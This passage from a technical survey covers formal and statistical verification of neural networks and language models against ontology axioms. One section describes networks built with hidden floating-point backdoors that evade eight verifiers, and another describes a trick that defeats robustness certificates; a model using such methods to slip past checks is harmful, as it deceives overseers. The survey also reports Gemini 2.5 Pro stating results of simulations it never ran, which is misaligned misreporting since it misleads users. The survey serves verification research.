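h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₁ ≤ δ and h₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − δ.

Setting δ = 1 forces h₁ = x₁ − x₂, and δ = 0 forces h₁ = 0. If the solver lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a single linear program, which is much faster to solve but allows values of h₁ that no input produces. This relaxed problem is enough for the example, because its lowest b when a ≥ 0 is 0. In a larger network, these impossible values can make the relaxed minimum negative even when no real input does, and the solver then has to fix some of the δs at 0 or 1.

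Large networks have too many units for either method alone, so verifiers push a whole set of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Plain ranges lose track of how units depend on each other. A zonotope keeps some of this information by writing every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that each lie between −1 and 1. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, the input to h₁ is 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, while a nonlinear function needs a straight-line approximation and an interval for the error. Here that gives

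h₁ = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

where ε₃ stands for the error. Then b = 0.25 + 0.25(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃), which lies between −0.5 and 1. The upper limit has improved from 1.5, but the zonotope still contains points with a ≥ 0 and b < 0.

Branch and bound deals with inconclusive results by splitting the problem. Cut the inputs at x₂ = 0.5:

- If x₂ ≤ 0.5, then b − a = 0.5 − h₂ is at least 0, so b is at least as high as a.
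- If x₂ ≥ 0.5, then b = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is at least 0.

The ranges now prove the axiom in each half, although they proved nothing over the whole region. If a half had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again. It can split on an input, as here, or on the two cases of a ReLU. Splitting on a ReLU suits networks with thousands of inputs. Ladner and colleagues found that the best tools of 2026 combine branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, after propagation has tightened the bounds.

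### Why no known method is always fast

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* restates the known result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. For the clause "p or q or not r", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting the outputs of all such units from 1 gives a score that equals 1 only when every clause is true.

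The inputs can be fractions, so the network also needs a way to reject them. For an input x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second score adds this up over all inputs. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some set of input values brings the first score to 1 while the second stays at 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method can do.

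Some cases are easier than the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles were solvable, and four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks.

### When the input is a photograph or a sentence

The region D was easy to state for two numbers between 0 and 1. It is harder to state for a network that classifies satellite photographs under an ontology in which every port lies on water. If D contains all possible images, it consists almost entirely of noise, and a violation there gives no information about ports. There is also no formula over pixels that defines water.

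The usual solution is to consider only a small box of inputs around one photograph, in which each pixel may change slightly. A proof then covers near-copies of that photograph but not photographs of other ports.

A competition benchmark called safeNLP does something similar for sentences. It starts with questions to medical chatbots and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. It adds versions with altered letters and words, along with paraphrases written by a language model, and uses another network to turn each version into a vector of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all the vectors for one original sentence, and a classifier with 128 hidden units should give every point in it the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Because of the embedding gap, a counterexample may be a vector that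 no sentence produces. A proof covers a new paraphrase only if the paraphrase's vector falls inside the box.

A generative network can also define the region. In one benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and a few settings and produces a slanted version of the digit. The task is to prove that a classifier correctly labels every image the generator can produce from a range of settings, and the verifier α,β-CROWN did this in 64 of 72 cases. The proofs do not cover any kind of slant that the generator can't draw.

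For the axiom about ports, one could train a second network g to recognise water and use it as a predicate:

for every x in D, if the Port score f(x) ≥ 0, then the water score g(x) ≥ 0.

The verifier can treat f and g as one larger network, but a proof would show only that the two networks agree. If both learned from photographs in which wet tarmac looks like water, f could classify an inland container yard as a port, g could find water there, and the specification would hold even though the axiom failed. A counterexample would not show which network was at fault, since either might be wrong. NeSAL, a specification language that allows such predicates, had no implementation when Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed the field.

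Another competition benchmark already uses one neural network to check another's output. A generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such queries and refuted 12. These proofs concern the estimated distance, so they apply to the distance shown in the picture only to the extent that the second network estimates it accurately.

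### Sizes reached in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. On the main set of benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that vary | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
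| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

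The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every query about it. The size of the input region matters at least as much. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cover a large square of possible values. Another benchmark covers every state of a control system, but each state is only two to six numbers. For image classifiers, each proof covers small changes to one picture. Proving an axiom about all places would require coverage as wide as in the small-input benchmarks, but on networks with thousands of inputs.

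Transformers are hard to verify even when small. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but this is weak evidence because the designers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample. A faulty tool that always output "proved" could have got the same score.

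The organisers marked one answer by α,β-CROWN and 94 by NeuralSAT as wrong. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The organisers can test counterexamples, but not the answer "proved". Their long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

### Prompts instead of vectors

The number of possible prompts for a language model grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model must try every prompt in the worst case, since any prompt it skips could violate the property.

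This limit applies to claims about arbitrary prompts. If an application only inserts one of 200 country names into a fixed question, running the model on all 200 prompts checks every possible input.

A verifier with access to the weights can instead work with continuous regions around a prompt's vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used this approach on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to check whether the most probable next token stays the same throughout a region. The method certified 20 of 50 prompts at a radius of 0.002. It multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor, which had to be raised from 1.5 to 2 before tests stopped finding false certificates. The certificates are therefore well-tested estimates rather than proofs. A region this small also contains only slight numerical variations of one prompt, not other ways of asking about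 capitals.

In theory, the problem is even harder for transformers than for ReLU networks. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one input. (An encoder reads a whole text and outputs a verdict rather than more text.) For the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, this is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly in every case. It becomes decidable if the encoder uses fixed-width numbers, as real computers do. But some versions of the problem are then NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time.

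A deployed language model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a program could in principle try them all. Undecidability therefore limits general methods, but the practical obstacle to checking one particular model is the number of prompts.

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler device for which exact algorithms exist. The automaton has a finite number of states and reads text one token at a time. Each move between states has a weight. The automaton multiplies the weights along each path that the text allows, then adds the products.

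The conversion begins with attention, the operation that lets a transformer use earlier tokens. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors, one from each earlier token, and each weight depends on that token and the current one. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, can compute the same average by updating the total weight and the average so far. The construction as printed divides by the total weight one time too many, but omitting the last division fixes this. The weights also depend on the final token, which the recurrent network has not yet read, so its memory needs a separate average for every token that might come last.

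The next step uses a table of the recurrent network's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. If every row is a combination of the same d rows, an automaton with d states can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise, approximating the table gives an approximate automaton.

This table is far too large in practice. With GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of only two tokens, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The construction also covers only a single layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on a real transformer. Even if the approximation succeeded, a proof about the automaton would guarantee less about the model. If their probabilities differ by a total of ε over all texts, the model could break an axiom with probability up to ε/2 even when the automaton never does.

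### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers prove statements about networks that calculate with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation and the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

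*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used numerical errors of this kind to show that two verifiers were unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave completely differently on different computers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. In some environments, the sum triggers a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. One of their networks had an accuracy of 98.11% in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic. Another had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor.

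Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations. All of them detected the easiest backdoor that depends on addition order, but none detected the hardest one or the backdoor that depends on precision. A verifier that computes ranges adds the terms in one order, so its ranges may miss results from other orders. None of the eight environments tested triggered the hardest order-dependent backdoor, although some orders of addition would.

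These networks were built to deceive, so they don't show how much the problem matters for ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a certifier that bounds how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. It approves an image if the winning score is so far ahead that no change to the image within a given radius could overturn it. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the radii people normally use, between 0.14 and 0.3, found none.

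Murray then added a large constant to the last hidden layer of each network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. The search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, for a classifier of colour photographs. So the gap seems harmless for an honestly trained network, but not for one from an untrusted source.

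Szász and colleagues believe that closing the gap will require a verifier to make strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, such as a fixed order of operations, and to follow them exactly. Murray's certifier instead calculates how far rounding could move the scores and requires that much extra margin. The theory behind it has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies the theory does not. The method covers ordinary feedforward networks but not attention.

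In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) avoid rounding altogether. A language model wrote their networks' weights from a description of the task, and most are small whole numbers or short binary fractions. They prove that 32-bit arithmetic computes each sum exactly, in any order, if all its terms are multiples of the same fraction and their absolute values add up to at most 2²⁴ times that fraction. Running the network on every input then proves how it behaves. Using this and related methods, they certified 12 of 15 small networks, including a card-number checker that they certified for all 10¹⁶ possible inputs. The guarantee no longer holds if the hardware switches to 16-bit numbers.

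The network worked out by hand meets this condition if its inputs are multiples of 1/256. Its proof therefore still holds in 32-bit arithmetic, even though both scores are exactly 0 at (0.5, 0.5), which leaves no margin for rounding error. Training rarely produces such convenient weights, so for most networks a verifier has to bound the rounding errors instead.

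## How well do language models' answers satisfy logical constraints?

No solver can yet prove that a large language model's answers satisfy an axiom for every prompt it might receive. But anyone who can run the model can ask it about particular places and check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

To test Capital ⊑ City in this way, the tester lists some places and writes two statements about each, such as "Canberra is a capital" (A) and "Canberra is a city" (B). The axiom becomes one constraint per place, A → B, which fails only if A is true and B is false. "Nothing is both a city and a country" also becomes one constraint per place, which fails only if the place is said to be both. "No country has two capitals" needs a constraint for every country and every pair of places, so 200 countries and 1,000 places give about 100 million. The tester then gets the model's probability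 for each statement and scores how well the probabilities satisfy the constraints. The test needs no reference answers, because the constraints must hold whichever places are really capitals.

### From probabilities to a score

Richardson and colleagues call their framework for such tests ModelLog. Its basic unit is the prediction event, a proposition such as the claim that "city" is a valid continuation of "Canberra is a". Logical formulas connect these propositions.

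ModelLog rescales a token's raw probability p by multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) by e^H and converting the result back into a probability. H is the entropy of the most likely tokens, for example those that together hold 95% of the probability, and e^H is roughly the number of plausible alternatives. In the example about computers and airplanes, e^H is about 53 after "A computer is not an" and 61 after "A computer is an". The formula then gives "airplane" a probability of 0.23 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, although Richardson and colleagues report 0.58 and 0.001. In both pairs of values, "airplane" is much more probable in the sensible sentence, but 0.23 would not reach a threshold of one half.

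ModelLog needs no threshold, because it works with the probabilities themselves. Suppose that A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.7. There are four ways to assign truth values:

| A | B | Weight | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | satisfied |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | violated |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | satisfied |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | satisfied |

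The satisfying rows add up to 0.73. This sum is the weighted model count, with "model" in its logical sense.

A satisfaction of 0.73 sounds respectable, but coin flips would do better. If both statements had probability 0.5, each row would weigh 0.25 and the count would be 0.75. ModelLog therefore reports how much of the possible improvement over chance the network achieves:

(0.73 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = −0.08

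A score of 1 means perfect satisfaction and 0 means no better than chance.

Some constraints are much easier to satisfy by chance than others. ModelLog measures a constraint's informativeness as −log₂ of the probability that random truth values satisfy it, which gives 0.42 bits for A → B. "If A and B, then C" holds for seven of the eight possible truth assignments and carries only 0.19 bits, while "exactly one of A and B" carries 1 bit. A list of n statements that must all be true carries n bits. Ordinary training on text has this last form, since it rewards a network for treating every token that occurs as a valid continuation. The ModelLog score could also serve as a training signal.

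### The assumption of independence

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.3 assumes that A and B are independent. Without this assumption, the probability of "A true, B false" could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, depending on how A and B are related. Satisfaction then lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and the corrected score between −0.2 and 0.2, so even its sign depends on the assumption.

Paraphrases show the drawback more clearly. If A and B mean the same thing and each has probability 0.5, the weighted count for "A if and only if B" is 0.5. Yet someone who has no idea whether A is true can still be certain that A and B have the same truth value.

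Richardson and colleagues defend the independence assumption as a deliberate abstraction. Each probability comes from a separate query, and they want any dependence to come from the constraints rather than the network's distribution. The assumption keeps the computation exact and simple, but the score rises with the model's confidence as well as its consistency.

### Where larger networks score lower

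Richardson and colleagues applied ModelLog to the ProbCT test suite. They took facts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and YAGO, a database of facts about named things, and inserted them into sentence templates. Another language model filtered out unnatural or false sentences. In a check of 50 items from each set, two people each agreed with at least 88% of the items the filter had kept.

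The tests covered 12 pretrained models from three families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of examples on which the smallest and the largest model in each family beat chance.

| Constraint | Example | Gemma-3, 270M → 12B | Llama-3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, so a retriever is a mammal. | 81.0 → 40.4 | 52.7 → 35.2 | 76.4 → 56.4 |
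| Implication | If a retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. | 79.7 → 45.2 | 68.7 → 50.0 | 82.8 → 64.1 |
| Negation | A retriever either is or is not a dog. | 18.5 → 19.2 | 23.1 → 22.7 | 17.2 → 20.9 |
| Exclusive classes | A retriever is either a mammal or a reptile. | 48.7 → 54.7 | 64.0 → 60.0 | 58.2 → 65.9 |
| Exclusive places | Paris is either in France or in Germany. | 18.5 → 23.8 | 31.5 → 16.1 | 9.1 → 12.6 |

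The implication row is the closest to Capital ⊑ City, and in all three families the largest network does much worse on it than the smallest. Individual examples suggest why. After "Satsuma is a type of", the smallest Gemma network gives "mandarin" a calibrated probability of 0.03 and "fruit" 0.76, while the largest gives "mandarin" 0.62 and "fruit" 0.12. On the constraint "if it is a mandarin, it is a fruit", the small network scores 0.97 and the large one scores −1.17.

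The large network has learned that a satsuma is a mandarin, and a writer who knows this is unlikely to write "fruit". The network's low probability for "fruit" therefore need not mean that it would answer "no" if asked whether a satsuma is a fruit. Calibration can't fix this, because it multiplies the odds of two words that follow the same text by the same factor, which never changes their order. The small network passes largely because the constraint's premise counts as false, just as a network that knew no capitals would perfectly satisfy Capital ⊑ City.

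Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger networks reason worse. In a variant of the test, they required the model to accept all the true statements in an example, so it no longer got credit for judging a premise false. Scores for implication and transitivity then stopped falling with model size in Gemma and Qwen, but not in Llama.

The low scores for places also need careful interpretation, because the test requires exactly one of two statements to be true, while a disjointness axiom allows both to be false. A network that gives low probabilities to both "France" and "Germany" directly after "Paris is in" fails the test without placing Paris in two countries. Two other calibration methods, which generally give higher probabilities, raised the largest Gemma network's pass rate from 24% to 44% and 59%. This suggests that in many of the failures, both statements counted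 as false. The pass rate for negation stayed below 24% under every calibration, so that failure is harder to attribute to the readout.

### Betting against a network's probabilities

Another way to score the answers is to check whether any consistent set of opinions could lie behind them. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever the facts are. With A at 0.9 and B at 0.7, a trader can sell half a ticket on A for 0.45 and buy half a ticket on B for 0.35. Every capital is a city, so B is true whenever A is, and the ticket on B covers any payout on A. The trader keeps at least 0.10.

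Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest such profit with a linear program. If pᵢ is the price of statement i, the trader chooses stakes bᵢ, positive to buy and negative to sell, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The profit is

max over b, min over w, of Σᵢ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ),

where w runs over the possible combinations of truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The profit also equals the smallest shift that would make the prices coherent, if no price may move further than that. Here both prices could move to 0.8, a shift of 0.1. For an ontology, the possible combinations are those that some interpretation of the ontology allows, so a profit of zero means that some mixture of such interpretations yields exactly these probabilities.

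This differs from ModelLog's score, as four invented pairs of probabilities for A → B illustrate:

| P(A) | P(B) | Satisfaction | Corrected score | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.73 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second pair scores better than chance although it breaks the laws of probability, since a place cannot be more likely to be a capital than to be a city. The third pair expresses ignorance coherently, but ModelLog gives it no credit. Neither measure penalises the last pair, even if the place is Paris.

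An earlier paper, *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), predicted that language models would be vulnerable to Dutch books, and found that ChatGPT was vulnerable because it did not recognise when sentences had the same meaning. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, also review benchmarks from 2020 onwards that checked whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased, change when it is negated, and respect transitivity. The recent tests also measure probabilities and include newer models.

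### Newer models and reasoning

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and had the models give a probability for each event in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. No newer model had a lower figure than GPT-OSS-120B. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence varied by a factor of about 100, while the error scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

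GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its remaining incoherence was not mainly random noise. Its answers were less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. When a single prompt asked about all 14 events, the profit fell almost to zero.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found that models' answers are more consistent when related questions are asked together. One of their checks, which has the form of a subclass axiom, is that a film can't be more likely to be rated at least 95% than at least 90%. When they asked related questions in separate chats, answers broke the probability axioms in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of check. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of scenarios, and Gemma-4-31B's in one of 30.

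These results show that the models can apply the rules when related questions appear together. The results are weaker evidence about stored facts, because a model can adjust a later answer to match an earlier one. A better test of whether the stored facts conform to an ontology is to ask if Canberra is a capital in one session and if it is a city in another.

Reasoning before answering helps in a similar way. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins, gave models the exact probabilities linking each class to experimental results, and asked them to update their probabilities as results came in. The models were far off without reasoning, but recent ones came close to the exact answer when they reasoned first. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal answer closely once it could run Python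 code. The prompt contained all the facts, so this tested inference rather than recall.

Without reasoning, even a recent model can fail on simple negation. Li and colleagues used 160 items, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked whether it is true that the label applies and whether it is true that it does not. The probabilities a model gives to these two statements should add up to 1. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, with its reasoning mode off, and Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text.

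| Readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs | "No" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability stated in its answer | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

The two Qwen readouts use the same weights, but one rejects both a statement and its denial, while the other is more likely to accept both. Other models do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the rule relating a statement to its denial. They point out that a system could pass all their checks by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every denial 2/3, whatever the item.

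### Bounding how often an axiom fails

All these tests report averages over a particular set of questions. A statistical certificate instead bounds how often a property fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) draws such prompts from a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose nodes are things and whose links are relations. The method, originally called QuaCer-C, turns a random part of the graph into a question, swaps in synonyms and adds distracting text. The certificate is a high-confidence range for the probability that the model answers correctly. The paper reports these ranges for medical and general questions.

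*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a programming language. The user specifies a graph, a way to sample parts of it, templates that turn each part into a prompt, and a test for acceptable answers. Lumos draws prompts independently, counts how many answers pass, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for the unknown pass rate that uses no approximation, even for small samples. In one application, Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain. In another, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance, at 95% confidence, of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it.

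To test an ontology axiom such as "every capital is a city", each sample could combine a random place with a random wording of the questions. The program asks the model whether the place is a capital and whether it is a city, and records a violation if the model answers yes to the first and no to the second. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of finding no violations in 300 samples would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After such a result, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The usual Clopper–Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.2%, because it also allows for error in the other direction. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 samples without a violation.

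The bound can be weaker evidence than it seems. If the model calls only 30 of the 300 places capitals, the other 270 pass trivially. Among places it calls capitals, the 30 passes show only that the violation rate is below about 9.5%. Sampling can also miss a rare error entirely. If the model always fails on one of 200 equally likely places, 300 random samples miss that place 22% of the time. Checking all 200 places would be better.

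A proof that, according to the network, every capital is a city would rule out exceptions in the region it covers. A certificate allows exceptions, and about one in 20 certificates at 95% confidence may be wrong. To be 95% sure that the bounds for 20 axioms all hold, one can test each axiom at 99.75% confidence, but 300 samples without a violation then bound each violation rate only at about 2%. However, a certificate needs no access to the weights and applies to the system as it runs, including any rounding. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that proofs from the weights do not scale to current language models and that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, which makes a bound on their frequency the realistic goal.

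A certificate also guarantees nothing about prompts from another distribution. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer only when their stated confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise pass the question on. A threshold chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, was meant to keep Qwen2.5-7B's error rate below 20%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the error rate was 30.8%. Similarly, a certificate for questions about well-known capitals would not cover questions about small towns, or prompts from someone looking for failures.

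### Do prompts measure wording or knowledge?

All these methods may measure how a model reacts to sentences rather than what it has stored. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their questions, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Most of the remarks significantly increased the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, and some increased it about tenfold. Li and colleagues worded the same denial both as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's probabilities for the two wordings differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its error on negation. Part of what looks like a logical failure may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing.

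*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) argues that training on text makes inconsistent answers unavoidable. Suppose that half the writers in a collection say that The Hague is the capital of the Netherlands and half deny it, and that the first group wrote 80% of the informal texts and 20% of the formal ones. A network that predicts these texts perfectly gives the statement a probability of 0.8 in an informal setting and 0.2 in a formal one, and more data of the same kind would not change these probabilities.

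Wording matters more for some facts than for others. Dragonevskiy asked Qwen2.5-7B about various relations, using yes/no questions in Russian and true/false questions in English, and combined bets on denials with bets on different versions of one statement. Out of a maximum of 0.5, the median profit was 0.000 for which city is the capital of which country, 0.43 for which mountain is higher and 0.48 for which river is longer. If only the wording mattered, answers about capitals should have been as unstable as answers about mountains. Their stability is some evidence that the model stores those facts, but it answered nearly everything with extreme confidence, which can make its answers look coherent even when it is guessing.

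The choice of answer options can also cause errors, however the statements are worded. In an early run of the same experiment, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", and this overlap reversed the recorded answers. Comparing answers to the same statement across formats revealed the mistake.

A tester can randomly choose a paraphrase for each prompt, so that the violation rate covers the whole list of paraphrases. The tester can also ask about A twice in different words and compare the inconsistency between those two answers with the inconsistency between the answers about A and its denial. If the second inconsistency is no larger than the first, the result is evidence of unstable answers rather than a broken rule.

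## Can a language model's facts be extracted and then checked by a reasoner?

One can copy as many facts as possible from a language model into a database, a step researchers call materialisation, and then check the whole database against an ontology. This can reveal violations that nobody thought to look for, whereas a tester who writes questions about capitals will only find violations that involve capitals.

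### From one name to 100 million triples

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, introduced a method called GPTKB. It starts from a single seed entity, for which they chose Vannevar Bush, an early advocate of linking documents to one another. A program then repeats three steps:

1. It asks the language model for facts about the entity in the form of triples, at least one of which must state what kind of thing the entity is.
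2. It asks the language model which objects in these triples are named entities, such as MIT, rather than dates, numbers or general phrases.
3. It puts each new named entity in a queue and later asks about it in the same way.

The choice of seed matters little, because most well-known things are only a few links apart. The program reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

The raw triples often use several names for the same thing. The first run produced 788,000 relation names, including instanceOf, isA and InstanceOf. The program merged a relation into a more frequent one if the embeddings of their names were similar enough. It merged two entries for people only if they had the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their triples in common.

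The group later repeated the process with stronger language models in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026).

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
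| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of prompts | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Duration | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Triples rated true by an automated judge | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

The judging methods changed between versions, so the last row is only a rough comparison. In the first version, the judge rated another 61% of triples "plausible".

### The audit of GPTKB v1.5

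Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined the GPT-4.1 database. To measure accuracy, they drew 100 triples at each distance from the seed and searched the web for each triple's subject and object. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then compared each triple with the top five results and rated 75% of the triples true. This share did not fall with distance from the seed. Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples by hand and also found 75% true.

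Ghosh and colleagues also collected 50 triples that they could not verify by hand. In 32, the object was wrong, though usually related to the right one. In nine, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other nine had a dubious relation, probably because the program merged relations with different meanings.

Ghosh and colleagues then looked for violations of logical rules. If A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse, but only 16% of spouse triples had a counterpart in the other direction. Among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations, sibling had the highest share, at 23%. To check whether the extraction had missed the counterparts, they asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing half of 100 spouse statements. It gave the expected person in 9% of cases, nothing in 13%, and another answer in the remaining 78%, which they count as hallucinations. Incomplete extraction therefore explains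 only a small part of the asymmetry. They conclude that the language model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the experiment tested recall in the reverse direction, and a language model can fail at that while correctly identifying the relation as symmetric.

The audit found type mismatches in more than 4,000 family triples, where a fictional character has a real person as a relative or the reverse. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* is married to Eliza Hamilton, but when the program later prompted GPT-4.1 about "Eliza Hamilton", the output described the historical woman. The children relation also has both names and numbers as objects. In addition, 112,000 subjects have an alias that is a separate entity in the database.

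### What each checker treats as an error

Before checking a database extracted from a language model, someone has to match its vocabulary to the ontology's. GPTKB v1.5 has 381,000 relations even after merging, and several may correspond to the ontology's capitalOf. Once the vocabularies match, a reasoner, a SHACL validator or a graph model checker can test the triples.

A description logic reasoner treats the triples as an ABox and checks them for contradictions. Under the open-world reading, it infers missing facts instead of reporting them as errors. If the ontology states that the spouse relation is symmetric, the reasoner infers the missing counterparts, and the 84% failure rate disappears. The reasoner also can't usefully answer questions about 100 million triples of which a fifth may be false, because a single contradiction entails every statement. It has to isolate small sets of conflicting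 facts or check each entity separately with its neighbours.

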